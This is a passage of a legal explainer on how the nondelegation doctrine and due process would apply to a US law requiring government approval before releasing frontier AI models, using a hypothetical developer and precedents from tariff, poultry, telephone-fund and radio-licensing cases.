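# Nondelegation, due process and laws requiring government approval before an AI system is released

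## Approval regimes and the two constitutional objections

An approval regime is a law under which a product may not be released until an official or an authorized body has approved it. The United States already has several. A company cannot sell a new drug before the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and a utility cannot run a nuclear reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some bills in Congress would require similar approval for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, but as of December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing one.

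If Congress passed such a law, developers could challenge it in court on two grounds. They could argue that Congress had given its lawmaking power to someone else, and that the government was taking their liberty or property without due process, which mostly means without fair notice and a fair hearing. Both objections are much older than AI, and judges developed them in cases about tariffs, poultry sales, a teaching job and disability benefits.

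### What separates approval from other rules

Under an approval regime, a product stays off the market by default until the regulator approves it. Suppose a hypothetical company, Tern Labs, has finished training a model and wants to start selling access on Monday. If the agency has not responded by then, Tern cannot release the model. Delay at a slow or understaffed agency therefore blocks the model as surely as a refusal would.

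Unlike an approval requirement, a stop order lets a developer release a system without asking permission. An official who objects has to act, usually by showing that a condition in the statute is met. A reporting duty is weaker still, since the developer only has to file the required information and can then proceed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, imposed such a duty on companies that were developing the largest models or intended to (Institute for Law & AI, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, 2024). Under a ban, a developer cannot apply for permission because the legislature has already decided. The European Union's AI Act, for example, forbids systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people.

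Statutes can blur these lines. Suppose Tern had to give notice and wait 90 days, but could release on day 91 unless the agency objected. The agency would have a power to issue stop orders, combined with a waiting period, because Tern could still release if the agency did nothing. The wait might make the law feel like an approval regime to the people subject to it.

Both constitutional objections are affected by whether a law bars release until the government approves it or allows release until the government stops it. Congress delegates very little when it writes a ban itself, but an approval regime leaves someone else to decide about each product, so the nondelegation question depends heavily on the statutory words that guide the decision. In due process cases, courts more readily recognize a loss when a stop order takes away a freedom the developer already had than when a refusal leaves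 the developer where it was.

### The nondelegation doctrine

Article I of the Constitution begins by vesting "all legislative powers herein granted" in Congress. Courts infer that Congress may not give its legislative power to anyone else, a rule called the nondelegation doctrine. Courts do not apply it strictly, because Congress cannot set every railway rate or inspect every drug. The cases are about how much Congress must decide before leaving the rest to others.

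The usual answer to the nondelegation objection comes from the Supreme Court's *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Company v. United States* (1928). The Tariff Act of 1922 directed the President to adjust import duties to match the difference between the cost of making a product at home and in the main competing country. President Coolidge used this power to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer contested the extra two cents. The Court upheld the act. Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress may delegate a choice of this kind if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for the delegate to follow. The principle in this act was close to a formula. The act also capped any change at 50 percent, the size of Coolidge's increase, and the President could not change a duty until an expert commission had investigated and heard the interested parties.

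The importer reasonably objected that nobody could measure foreign production costs precisely, so the President would be using judgment at every step. Taft granted that the figure might be hard to determine but thought Congress's aim was perfectly clear. That reply is useful to anyone defending an AI approval law, since nobody can precisely measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. But it is of limited help, because Congress had told the President to cancel out a single quantity, the cost difference. An official told to refuse models that pose "unreasonable risk" has to estimate the risk and also decide how much is too much.

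In 1935 the Supreme Court twice found that Congress had delegated power without providing an intelligible principle to guide its use. Both cases involved the National Industrial Recovery Act, a Depression-era emergency statute.

The Supreme Court's *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935) concerned a section that let the President forbid interstate shipments of "hot oil", meaning oil produced or taken from storage in excess of state quotas. Anyone who disobeyed risked a fine, six months in prison or both. The Court found no policy on hot oil in the statute, no standard for the President to apply, and no fact that he had to find before acting, so he was free to forbid the shipments or not. The act opened with a long list of aims, including removing obstructions to commerce, making the fullest use of industrial capacity and conserving natural resources, but Congress had not required the President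 to choose among them. His order contained no findings either.

Justice Cardozo, the only dissenter, agreed that the statute needed a standard but thought it had one. He reasoned that the President could act on only one commodity and by only one means, and that the act, read fairly as a whole, bound him to the aims in its first section. On the majority's view, a statute that let an official forbid the release of "any frontier model", with no further guidance, would lack a standard, as the hot oil section did.

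Cardozo switched sides four months later, in the Supreme Court's *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935). Another section of the same act let trade associations draft "codes of fair competition" for their industries. Once the President approved a code, it bound everyone in the trade, and violating it was a crime. Prosecutors charged a Brooklyn poultry business with violating the New York live poultry code. Ten of the counts were for letting customers pick out individual chickens.

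This delegation was worse than the one in the oil case, where it was at least clear what the President was regulating. Congress had never defined "fair competition", so a code could cover wages, hours, sales methods or anything else that might help an industry recover. Cardozo, concurring, called the scheme "delegation running riot". The act also had no real procedure. The Supreme Court contrasted it with the law governing the Federal Trade Commission, which has to issue a complaint, hold a hearing and support its findings with evidence that a court can review. Before approving a code, the President had to find only that the association was representative, that the code did not promote monopoly, and that it would tend to further the act's policy. The justices treated the last finding as mere opinion. They also rejected the idea that trade associations could write laws because they knew their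 own business best.

The National Industrial Recovery Act let the President "approve" codes of law for whole industries, whereas an official who approves a product applies a law to one case. In Schechter Poultry, the Supreme Court contrasted the poultry code with radio licensing, in which a commission heard evidence and worked within limits set by Congress. An AI approval law is closer to radio licensing, so it starts out less vulnerable to a nondelegation objection.

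The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much power only in its two decisions of 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s note on *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the most recent case in which the Court rejected such a challenge.

### Due process: is anything at stake, and what procedure is owed?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive a person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth puts the same limit on the states. Companies count as persons for this purpose. Courts freely use cases decided under one amendment to interpret the other, so a federal AI law and a state one would face much the same due-process tests. Article I's limit on delegation, however, applies to Congress and not to state legislatures. State courts apply their own delegation rules under their state constitutions, some of them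 stricter than the federal one.

A court decides whether a person has a protected interest in liberty or property before it decides what procedure the government owes. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Board of Regents of State Colleges v. Roth* (1972). David Roth taught political science at a Wisconsin state university on a one-year appointment. The university declined to rehire him and gave him neither reasons nor a hearing. The Court held that it owed him neither. To have property in a benefit, a person needs more than a desire for it. He needs "a legitimate claim of entitlement to it", based on an existing rule or understanding, such as a statute or a contract. Roth's appointment ended on June 30, and no rule promised him another. The Court also found that he had not been deprived of liberty. It read liberty to include working in any of the common occupations of life, but a teacher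 whom one university declines to rehire remains free to look for work at others.

For Tern Labs, much depends on how Congress words the approval statute. If the agency "may" approve models in its discretion, Tern has little more than a hope of approval. If the agency "shall" approve any model that meets listed tests, Tern has something much closer to an entitlement. A footnote in *Roth* supports this reading. It describes an older case about an applicant who wanted to practice before the Board of Tax Appeals. The board had published eligibility rules, and the justices thought those rules gave the applicant a protected claim even though the board had kept discretion to refuse.

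The point is not settled. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986) the Court remarked that it had never held that people applying for government benefits, as opposed to people already receiving them, have such a claim. Tern could answer that it is asking for permission to sell something it made and owns, not for a benefit. It could also argue that it was deprived of liberty, though a refusal to approve one model looks rather like Roth's one lost job. Tern would have a much stronger case if an order shut it out of the AI business altogether.

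Suppose Tern gets past this step. How much procedure it can demand depends on three factors that the Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

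George Eldridge lost his Social Security disability benefits before any hearing. The government did not deny that he had a protected interest, but it argued that a hearing afterwards was enough, and the Court agreed. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* explains that anyone who won the later hearing received the missed payments in full.

Suppose the agency refuses Tern's model in a two-line letter, based on tests that Tern has never seen. Tern's interest is financial and less pressing than Eldridge's need for disability income. But back pay could fully compensate Eldridge, and nothing comparable exists for a developer whose model becomes outdated while rivals release theirs. The risk of error is considerable, because experts can disagree about what a test of dangerous capabilities shows. Tern knows its model well enough to spot a botched test, so letting it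 see the results and reply would probably catch mistakes. A full trial with live witnesses would add less, because the dispute is over technical records.

The government has a very strong interest in keeping a dangerous model off the market, particularly if the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the trained parameters), since nobody can recall them afterwards. But under an approval regime the model stays unreleased during the hearing, so the hearing takes agency time and staff without adding to the danger. By contrast, people continue to use the model during a hearing on a stop order. A court would probably require the agency to give reasons, disclose the main evidence (perhaps withholding details that would help an attacker) and consider a written reply before its refusal became final.

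### Vagueness

A law can also violate due process through its wording alone. Courts call a law void for vagueness when it is too unclear for people to know what it requires, or when it is too unclear to restrain the officials who enforce it. Vagueness is easily confused with the lack of an intelligible principle, but a law can lack an intelligible principle without leaving anyone unsure what is required. Suppose Congress let the President set any limit he liked on the computing power used to train a model, and he chose 10²⁶ operations. Developers would know exactly what the limit was, but Congress would have given the President no standard for choosing it.

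Courts demand less clarity from economic regulation than from criminal law or limits on speech. The Supreme Court gave its reasons in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), where it ruled for an Illinois village that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Economic rules often cover a narrow subject, and businesses can be expected to read the law before they act and ask the regulator if they are unsure. A mistake that leads to a civil fine also does less harm than one that leads to prison. Courts are stricter about limits on speech because people facing an unclear law may keep quiet about things they have a right to say.

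An approval regime fits this reasoning well, because a developer that applies for approval will learn the agency's view before it releases anything. Courts would probably review the law more strictly if it imposed prison terms for unapproved releases.

An approval law is more likely to be vulnerable over which models need approval. The Institute for Law & AI argues that a law covering "frontier models" without defining them would be unacceptably uncertain in scope. The Biden order had two definitions. One used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The other covered models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security", among other things. The threshold is clear but soon becomes outdated, since better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. The second definition follows the danger more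 closely but leaves far more room for dispute about which models it covers.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, which often comes up alongside nondelegation, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a little-used section of the Clean Air Act to push the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Court rejected the agency's reading of the section but left the section in force. Because a court applying this doctrine only interprets the statute, Congress can reverse the result by writing plainer words. If a court instead finds an unlawful delegation, it invalidates the statute, and Congress cannot save it by granting the same unlimited power more plainly. The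 two doctrines are still related in practice. According to the *Harvard Law Review*, Justice Kavanaugh, concurring in the 2025 case, suggested that the major questions doctrine had already met many of the concerns about broad delegations.

An agency that tried to build an approval regime for frontier models from an older statute would face an objection under this doctrine. A new statute requiring the agency to approve or refuse frontier models would remove most of the difficulty. Later changes to the regime could still raise the objection, and the Institute for Law & AI lists the doctrine among the obstacles to updating a regulatory definition quickly. If Congress wants the agency to adjust the computing threshold as the technology changes, the safest course is to write that power into the statute.

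## The Supreme Court's current test: FCC v. Consumers' Research

If Congress clearly gave an agency power over frontier AI releases, a court would judge the delegation by the intelligible principle test. The Supreme Court kept that test in June 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, when it upheld a charge on phone bills by six votes to three. The justices also argued about how precise Congress has to be and how much more it has to spell out when it delegates a large power, and an AI approval law would raise both questions.

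### The charge on phone bills

Phone companies have little reason to serve remote or poor customers cheaply, so for decades regulators set long-distance and business rates high enough to keep other people's rates low. In 1996 Congress replaced these hidden subsidies with an open one, the Universal Service Fund. Every company that provides interstate phone service must pay into it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) spends the money on discounts for low-income households (usually $9.25 a month), on networks in places that are expensive to reach, and on subsidies for schools, libraries and rural health care.

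The FCC, not Congress, sets the percentage of revenue that companies owe. It recalculates this rate every three months by dividing the fund's projected expenses by the companies' projected revenue. If the rate is 25 percent, a carrier expecting $100 million in revenue owes $25 million, which it may pass on to its customers. A private nonprofit company prepares the projections. The rate rose from under 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent in 2025, partly because the revenue it applies to has shrunk.

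Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, challenged the rate for the first quarter of 2022, which was 25.2 percent. It wanted the FCC to set the rate at zero. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in its favor in 2024. The judges doubted that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and that the FCC could leave so much to a private company. Without deciding either point, they held that the combination of the two delegations was unconstitutional, even if each would have been lawful alone.

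### A policy and its boundaries

Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear both the general policy the FCC must pursue and the boundaries of its power. She easily found the policy, which was that if most Americans have a communications service that is affordable and essential to modern life, other Americans should have it too, at carriers' expense.

The boundaries were harder to establish. Congress had told the FCC to collect contributions "sufficient" for universal service. The challengers read the word as only a minimum, which would leave the FCC free to collect any larger sum. Kagan read it as both a minimum and a maximum. Borrowing an example from the oral argument, she wrote that a friend asked to order sufficient food for five people has not followed instructions if 500 boxes of pizza arrive.

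A ceiling of this kind does little to limit the FCC unless Congress has also specified what the money is for. Kagan thought Congress had done so, because the FCC may subsidize a service only if it is affordable, most residential customers already subscribe to something like it, and it is essential to education, public health or public safety. Congress had also named the beneficiaries.

The weak point in this reasoning is that Congress told the FCC only to "consider the extent to which" a service meets some of these criteria. The FCC had maintained since 1997 that it must consider them all but that a service need not satisfy each one. Kagan treated every criterion as a requirement. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, accused the majority of rewriting the statute in order to save it, and his reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "consider". An AI approval law could avoid this problem by listing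 conditions a model must meet, which would limit the agency much more firmly than a list of risks to "consider". If the agency need only consider the risks, it decides for itself how much each one counts, and a later court may be less willing than Kagan was to treat them as requirements.

Other parts of the ruling would help such a law. Congress had described universal service as an "evolving level" of service, which the FCC would redefine as technology changed. The dissenters thought this let the agency write its own mandate. Kagan replied that a program built around a landline in every home would be obsolete by now, and that the FCC could change the services it paid for but not the criteria they had to meet. An AI agency could presumably likewise update its tests for dangerous capabilities, as long as Congress had decided which dangers count.

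The majority did not decide whether Congress could let the FCC fund "advanced" and "additional" services for schools, libraries and health-care providers without applying the usual criteria. Kagan explained in a footnote that the challengers had made no specific argument about the provisions that allow this. Gorsuch took the footnote as a sign that even the majority could not defend them. The footnote is weak evidence of that, but a provision that lets an agency go beyond the stated criteria, with nothing in their place, might still fail the current test.

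### Why the Court did not insist on a number

The challengers argued that the charge was a tax and that Congress must fix a rate or cap the total when it lets an agency set a tax. The Court had already rejected a special delegation rule for taxes in the barium dioxide case of 1928 and, unanimously, in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989). The challengers' rule would also have endangered the charges that fund the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators, since Congress set no rate or cap for many of those either.

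Kagan's other objection, that a numerical cap may not restrain an agency, applies well beyond taxes. If Congress let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion, the statute would contain a number, but the FCC could still do more or less as it liked. A limit in words can restrain an agency more than that. Gorsuch answered that even an absurd cap would be useful, because members of Congress would have to defend it to the people who would pay. He is right that a number makes it easier for voters to know whom to blame, but it does not necessarily give the agency any guidance.

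An AI approval law would therefore not need to state a maximum probability of disaster, at least under the current test. A computing threshold would not be enough to satisfy the test if the law let the agency refuse any model above the threshold for any reason.

The Court also rejected the Fifth Circuit's theory that two lawful delegations can add up to an unlawful one. The appeals court had relied on *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). There, the President could not freely remove certain officials, who could not freely remove the accounting board's members. Both restrictions weakened the President's control, so together they did more damage than either did alone. Kagan saw no such overlap in the phone case. The ordinary nondelegation doctrine stops agencies from legislating, while the private version stops private bodies from governing, so a law that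 comes close to violating one is no closer to violating the other. The majority found no private delegation problem because the FCC kept the final decision. If Congress paired an AI agency with private evaluators, a challenger would have to show that one of the two delegations was unlawful by itself.

### More power, more guidance

The intelligible principle test requires more guidance from Congress when a statute gives an agency broader power. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), illustrated this with two examples from the Clean Air Act. Congress did not have to tell the Environmental Protection Agency how to define "country elevators", a class of grain elevators exempt from certain rules, but it did have to give substantial guidance on setting national air-quality standards, which affect the entire economy. Both the majority and the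 dissenters in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* accepted this sliding scale.

In *Whitman*, the Court accepted fairly short guidance, which told the agency to set standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". Scalia took this to mean neither stricter nor weaker than necessary. The appeals court had wanted a definite criterion for how much pollution is too much, but Scalia replied that the Court had never demanded one, even for sweeping regulatory schemes. His reply is probably the most useful sentence in the case law for anyone defending an AI approval standard like "unreasonable risk".

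Control over every frontier release would fall near the air-quality end of the scale. Companies in many industries build on these models, so a refusal or a long delay would affect many people besides the developer. Gorsuch wrote in his 2025 dissent that Congress must give "far more detailed instructions" if it wants an agency to regulate an entire industry, and he cited the poultry case of 1935. A defender could answer that the AI agency would decide only whether a model may be released, not wages, prices or the many other matters that the poultry codes could cover, and that only a few developers would have to apply. These are reasonable points, but the power to keep a product off the market is still a significant one.

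Where a law falls on the scale may matter less than it seems. Scalia put the air-quality standards at the demanding end, but still found enough guidance in a single phrase about public health, read with the rest of the act. A law about frontier models would need something comparable, perhaps a short list of the harms Congress wants to prevent and an instruction about how strictly to prevent them. Nothing in the majority's approach suggests the law would need a detailed code.

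Which agency receives the power may also matter. Justice Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion in full but wrote a concurrence about independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot remove at will. When such an agency makes a bad decision, he argued, voters have no elected official to hold responsible. He suggested either giving the President control over these agencies or applying a stricter nondelegation test to them, perhaps by making them submit proposed rules to Congress. No other justice joined his concurrence. Still, Congress would invite this objection if it created an independent commission to try to shield AI approvals from politics, and could avoid it by giving the power to the Secretary of Commerce.

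Kavanaugh added that the doctrine plays an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy, where the President has his own constitutional powers. The government would surely cite that passage to defend an AI law aimed at weapons and cyberattacks.

### Justice Gorsuch's stricter test

Gorsuch set out his alternative in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had required sex offenders to register and had let the Attorney General specify how the law applied to people convicted before it passed. Five justices upheld the law, four of whom read it as requiring the Attorney General to register those earlier offenders as soon as feasible. Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, thought Congress had given the Attorney General the power "to write his own criminal code" for half a million people (quoted in American Constitution Society 2019).

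Gorsuch would replace the intelligible principle test with three permitted kinds of delegation, which Legal Planet's *Justice Gorsuch v. the Administrative State* (2019) summarizes:

- Congress makes the policy decisions and lets an agency fill in the details, under a standard precise enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has followed it.
- Congress writes a rule and makes its application depend on facts that the executive branch finds.
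- Congress gives the executive broad discretion in a field where the President already has authority, such as foreign affairs.

SCOTUSblog explains that Gorsuch regarded the barium dioxide case as consistent with the older tests. President Coolidge could raise the duty only after a finding about production costs, so the delegation belongs in the fact-finding category. Gorsuch objected that later courts had turned Taft's phrase into a much looser test, which lets an agency make the policy itself.

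For several years this test looked likely to become law. Justice Alito had voted to uphold the registration law but said he would reconsider the Court's approach if a majority were willing. Kavanaugh, who had not taken part in *Gundy*, wrote in a statement in *Paul v. United States* (2019) that Gorsuch's analysis might warrant further consideration. Alito, Kavanaugh and the three dissenters made a possible majority of five. But in 2025 Roberts and Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion, and Kavanaugh wrote that the existing test had perhaps survived because judges could not agree on a workable alternative.

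Gorsuch also applied the intelligible principle test in the phone case, rather than his own, because the challengers had argued that the charge failed even that most forgiving test. He concluded that a domestic tax needs a rate, or at least a cap. Thomas and Alito joined his dissent, which ends by calling for a return to the older tests soon. The Court never had to reject Gorsuch's alternative, but he now appears to be two votes short of a majority for it.

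Even if he found those votes, the effects might be smaller than people expect. *Slaying Leviathan (Or Not)*, a note in the *Virginia Law Review*, applied the traditional tests to a group of modern statutes and concluded that those tests would not transform the administrative state. An AI law could pass them too, but its drafters would have to be much more careful.

### The tariff case and Justice Thomas's distinction

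The Court returned to the separation of powers in February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had used a 1977 emergency statute to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. Six justices held that the statute's power to "regulate" importation did not include the power to impose tariffs. Three of them relied partly on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Nobody in the majority relied on the nondelegation doctrine, but several justices discussed it.

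Kavanaugh, dissenting with Thomas and Alito, argued that Congress may delegate more freely in foreign affairs and that the emergency statute contained enough limits anyway. Gorsuch answered in a concurrence that any looser rule should apply only where the President has constitutional power of his own. In peacetime the President has only the tariff power that Congress gives him. The same reasoning would apply to an AI approval law, since the President has no obvious inherent power to stop an American company from selling software at home. If Gorsuch is right, calling the law a national-security measure would not reduce the guidance Congress must give.

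Thomas also wrote a solo dissent with a quite different theory. He would bar Congress from delegating its "core legislative power", the power to make rules that set the conditions for depriving people of life, liberty or property, but would let it delegate its other powers as broadly as it likes. He draws this limit from the Due Process Clause as well as Article I, so for him the nondelegation and due process objections to an AI approval law partly merge. He argues that the founders saw importing goods as a privilege the government could refuse, not a private right, so Congress could delegate the tariff power to the President.

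The theory would do little to help regulators defend a law about American models. Thomas places the regulation of interstate commerce inside the core, and his example is a law that restricts drug shipments across state lines and punishes violations with fines or imprisonment. A law forbidding Tern Labs to sell its model to customers in other states looks much the same. A law requiring approval before anyone brought a foreign model into the country might fall outside the core. Thomas could then vote to strike down an approval rule for an American developer and uphold the same rule for a Chinese one, assuming that a court would treat a download as an import.

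Gorsuch, who usually agrees with Thomas about delegation, did not accept the distinction. He pointed out that the framers listed Congress's powers together without dividing them this way, and that Madison, Hamilton and others called powers over borrowing and foreign trade legislative. He added that the Court's delegation cases had never depended on whether a private right was involved.

### What the early statutes show

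Gorsuch and Thomas both say their tests recover the Constitution's original meaning, so the strength of those tests depends on the history, which scholars dispute. *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), by Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley, argued that the founding generation recognized no legal bar to delegating legislative power, as long as Congress kept control over its use. Ilan Wurman's *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021) answered that the early debates do support such a bar. Scholars also dispute the doctrine's later record. The law professor Cass Sunstein joked that it had enjoyed only one good year, 1935. A Boston University law professor who defends limits on delegation replies in *I'm Leavin' It (All) Up to You* that this was clever but not entirely accurate.

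The two sides often cite the same statutes. In 1790 Congress let three officials grant patents for inventions they considered "sufficiently useful and important". The same year, it set up a licensing system for trade with Indian tribes and let the President write the rules for license holders. Washington used this power to restrict liquor sales and make traders report intelligence. Kavanaugh cited both acts in the phone case as evidence that broad delegation began almost at once. Gorsuch replied that granting patents was never a traditionally legislative function, and Thomas, in the tariff case, treated trade with the tribes as foreign relations. These answers may be correct, but a rule becomes hard to test if its defenders can move each counterexample into an exempt category.

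Advocates of a strict rule can also point to the Second Congress, where the House rejected a proposal to let the President choose the postal routes, after members objected that this was Congress's job. But the postal act of 1792 left the Postmaster General some choice among roads.

A 1798 property tax is harder for them to explain because it applied to private property inside the country. Federal commissioners could change assessments "as shall appear to be just and equitable", and Nicholas Parrillo relied heavily on this power in *A Critical Assessment of the Originalist Case Against Administrative Regulatory Power* (2021). Gorsuch answers that Congress had capped the tax at $2 million and divided the total among the states. That answers a claim about taxes without caps but does not explain why the commissioners could have so much discretion over each person's share.

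The early law most similar to an AI approval law came later, after steamboat boiler explosions had killed many passengers. In 1838 Congress required owners to have hulls and boilers inspected, and barred them from carrying passengers or freight unless they met the act's conditions. The system worked badly, and in 1852 Congress created a stronger corps of federal inspectors and required boiler tests and the licensing of pilots and engineers. The senior inspectors could also make rules for how steamboats passed one another.

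These laws show that Congress required safety approval for a dangerous technology long before the modern regulatory agencies existed. They concerned private property in domestic commerce, so neither the foreign-affairs exception nor Thomas's idea of an import privilege explains them. They are weaker evidence about the founding, since the first came almost fifty years after the Constitution took effect. The 1852 act also set limits on boiler pressure, and nobody has found a measurement for AI models that tracks danger nearly as well.

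### Three invented statutes

Suppose Tern Labs applies for permission to release a model under one of three versions of the law. Each version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they differ only in what the agency must find before approving a model.

Under the first version, the agency may approve a model only if release is "in the public interest". This phrase would not automatically fail the current test. The Court has long held that "public interest" in a regulatory statute takes its meaning from the statute's purposes and does not mean the general welfare. If every other section of the act concerned weapons and cyberattacks, the agency could refuse Tern's model because it helped people make pathogens, but not because it might put translators out of work. The law would be more likely to fail if Congress had opened it with promises to protect jobs, children, competition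 and national strength. The agency could then refuse almost any model by choosing which aim to emphasize, much as the President could approve almost any poultry code.

Gorsuch would probably reject both forms of this law. In 2025 he accepted that "public interest" could have a concrete meaning in broadcasting, where the government allocates a limited supply of public airwaves. But he denied that the phrase keeps that meaning when Congress uses it in a new field, and approval of AI models has no settled practice that could give the phrase a concrete meaning.

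The second version allows release only if a model is "safe". This gives the agency a single aim, which a judge applying the current test could compare with the instruction to protect public health in *Whitman*. The agency would still have to decide how much risk is compatible with safety, but *Whitman* allows that. The law would probably survive, and its case would be stronger if Congress specified which harms the model must be safe from.

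It would have a harder time under Gorsuch's test. Suppose the agency finds that Tern's model gives a novice real help in making a nerve agent, and also helps thousands of chemists with legitimate work. Those are findings of fact, but whether the help to the chemists justifies the danger is a policy question that the word "safe" does not settle. A judge who followed Gorsuch would want Congress to answer it, perhaps by forbidding the agency to weigh benefits or by listing the kinds of help a model must not give.

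The third version requires the agency to approve a release if it would add less than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a biological, chemical or cyber attack that kills at least 1,000 people, and to refuse it otherwise. This would easily pass the current test. It also fits Gorsuch's fact-finding category, because Congress has chosen both the harms and the acceptable level of risk. Thomas would have less to object to, since Congress has set the condition for release.

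The risk is hard to measure. One team at the agency surveys experts and estimates that Tern's model would add a 1-in-50,000 chance of such an attack. Another team runs trials with volunteers, extrapolates from the results and arrives at 1 in 2,000. The agency must approve the model if it trusts the survey and refuse it if it trusts the trials, and Congress has not told it which method to use. Under the current test, choosing the method is an ordinary exercise of expert judgment. A stricter judge might see the choice as a policy decision presented as a finding of fact.

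Congress could narrow that choice by naming a test in the statute. It might require the government to approve a model if volunteers using it do no more than 5 percent better at a set of dangerous laboratory tasks than volunteers using an ordinary search engine. Two teams could still get different results, but they would be measuring the same thing. This version would be the easiest to defend before Gorsuch, but Congress would have to amend the law whenever the tasks stopped being a good guide to the danger.

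## Broadcast licenses: approval "in the public interest"

The FCC must grant a broadcast license if it finds that doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a standard with nothing like a 1-in-10,000 limit or a named laboratory test. It is probably the loosest standard the Supreme Court has upheld for a license, which makes it an attractive precedent for anyone defending a loosely worded AI approval law. But radio has a fixed supply of frequencies and AI does not, so the precedent is much weaker if the Court's ruling depended on that scarcity.

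### What a station needs before it transmits

Radio licensing began with an official who could issue licenses but not refuse them. A 1912 law required every station to have a license from the Secretary of Commerce. A court held that he could not refuse a qualified applicant just because the new station would interfere with existing ones, and in 1926 another held that he could not restrict a station's frequency, power or hours. He then stopped trying to regulate stations, and almost 200 new ones started broadcasting over the next seven months, on whatever frequencies they liked. "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard," Justice Frankfurter wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), usually called *NBC*. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a commission that could refuse licenses. The Communications Act of 1934 gave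 this power to the FCC on much the same terms.

*Application for license*, in the U.S. Code, sets out the current procedure. After announcing that it has accepted a broadcaster's application for filing, the FCC must wait at least 30 days before granting it. During this time, opponents can file a petition, which must allege specific facts and back them with sworn statements. If there is no substantial dispute of fact and the FCC finds that the license would serve the public interest, it must grant the license and explain why it rejected the objections. Otherwise it must hold a full hearing and tell the applicant beforehand exactly what is at issue. The applicant normally has the burden of proof.

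The words "shall grant" give an applicant only a weak claim to an entitlement, because the duty arises only after the FCC makes a finding that involves a great deal of judgment. Congress also provided that a license gives no right to a frequency beyond the license's term. An AI law that required an agency to approve models "in the public interest" would give applicants a similarly weak claim, even without a provision limiting their rights to the approval's term.

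### A phrase from railroad law

Congress was already using "public interest" as a standard for approving railroad deals. Under the Transportation Act of 1920, one railroad could take control of another if the Interstate Commerce Commission found, after a hearing, that this would be in the public interest. The commission let the New York Central lease two railroads in which it already owned most of the stock. A company with minority stakes in all three sued, arguing that the act contained no "intelligible principle", Chief Justice Taft's phrase from the barium dioxide case four years earlier.

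The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in *New York Central Securities Corporation v. United States* (1932). Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "public interest" was not a general reference to public welfare. Congress had passed the act to secure adequate transportation, and other provisions referred to the public's transportation needs and the enlargement of facilities. In that context, the phrase meant adequate service, economy, efficiency and the best use of the railroads. Hughes thought the delegation was essentially no different from letting the commission decide whether a rate was reasonable.

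This method narrows the phrase considerably. The commission could not have refused the leases on the ground that it disliked the railroad's politics or wanted to help farmers buy land. But it could decide how much competition to give up for greater efficiency, and Congress had exempted approved deals from the antitrust laws.

### The Gary station

The following year the Court applied the same reading to radio. WJKS, a station in Gary, Indiana, wanted the frequency that two Chicago stations shared. One was WIBO, a commercial station that carried many network programs, and the other belonged to a church. The Federal Radio Commission gave WJKS the frequency and ended both Chicago stations' licenses, although neither station had broken a rule. WIBO had cost about $346,000 and employed 55 people.

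The commission had several reasons for its decision. Congress had told it to divide radio service fairly among the states by population, and by its count Indiana had 22 percent less than its share while Illinois had 55 percent more. WJKS was the only station in Gary, and it made programs for steelworkers and immigrants from many countries. Chicago listeners could still get the same kinds of programs from other stations.

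The owners mainly argued that the decision was arbitrary, and an appeals court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Brothers* (1933). Hughes, again writing for the Court, addressed the delegation question briefly. He said the licensing standard did not confer unlimited power, because its meaning came from its context, the nature of radio, and the quality of the service that stations offered. He also said the commission had to consider the position of existing stations, which must not become "the victims of official favoritism". But their owners had no right to keep a frequency, because they had invested knowing that Congress could regulate the airwaves.

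The examiner who took the testimony had recommended that the commission refuse Gary's application. If the commission had done so, the courts would probably have upheld that decision too. The standard set out what the commission should consider but did not determine who should win.

### The network rules

The phrase faced a much harder test in *NBC*, because the FCC had used it to reorganize the radio industry. At the end of 1938, about half of the country's 660 commercial stations belonged to national networks. NBC and CBS controlled more than 85 percent of nighttime broadcasting power, and their contracts generally stopped stations from carrying other networks' programs. In 1939 a smaller network, Mutual, won exclusive rights to the World Series and offered the games to stations around the country. NBC and CBS enforced their contracts, so thousands of people could not hear the games.

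After 73 days of hearings with 96 witnesses, the FCC issued rules against these and several related practices. It announced that it would refuse a license to any station whose contracts contained the forbidden terms, rather than regulating the networks directly.

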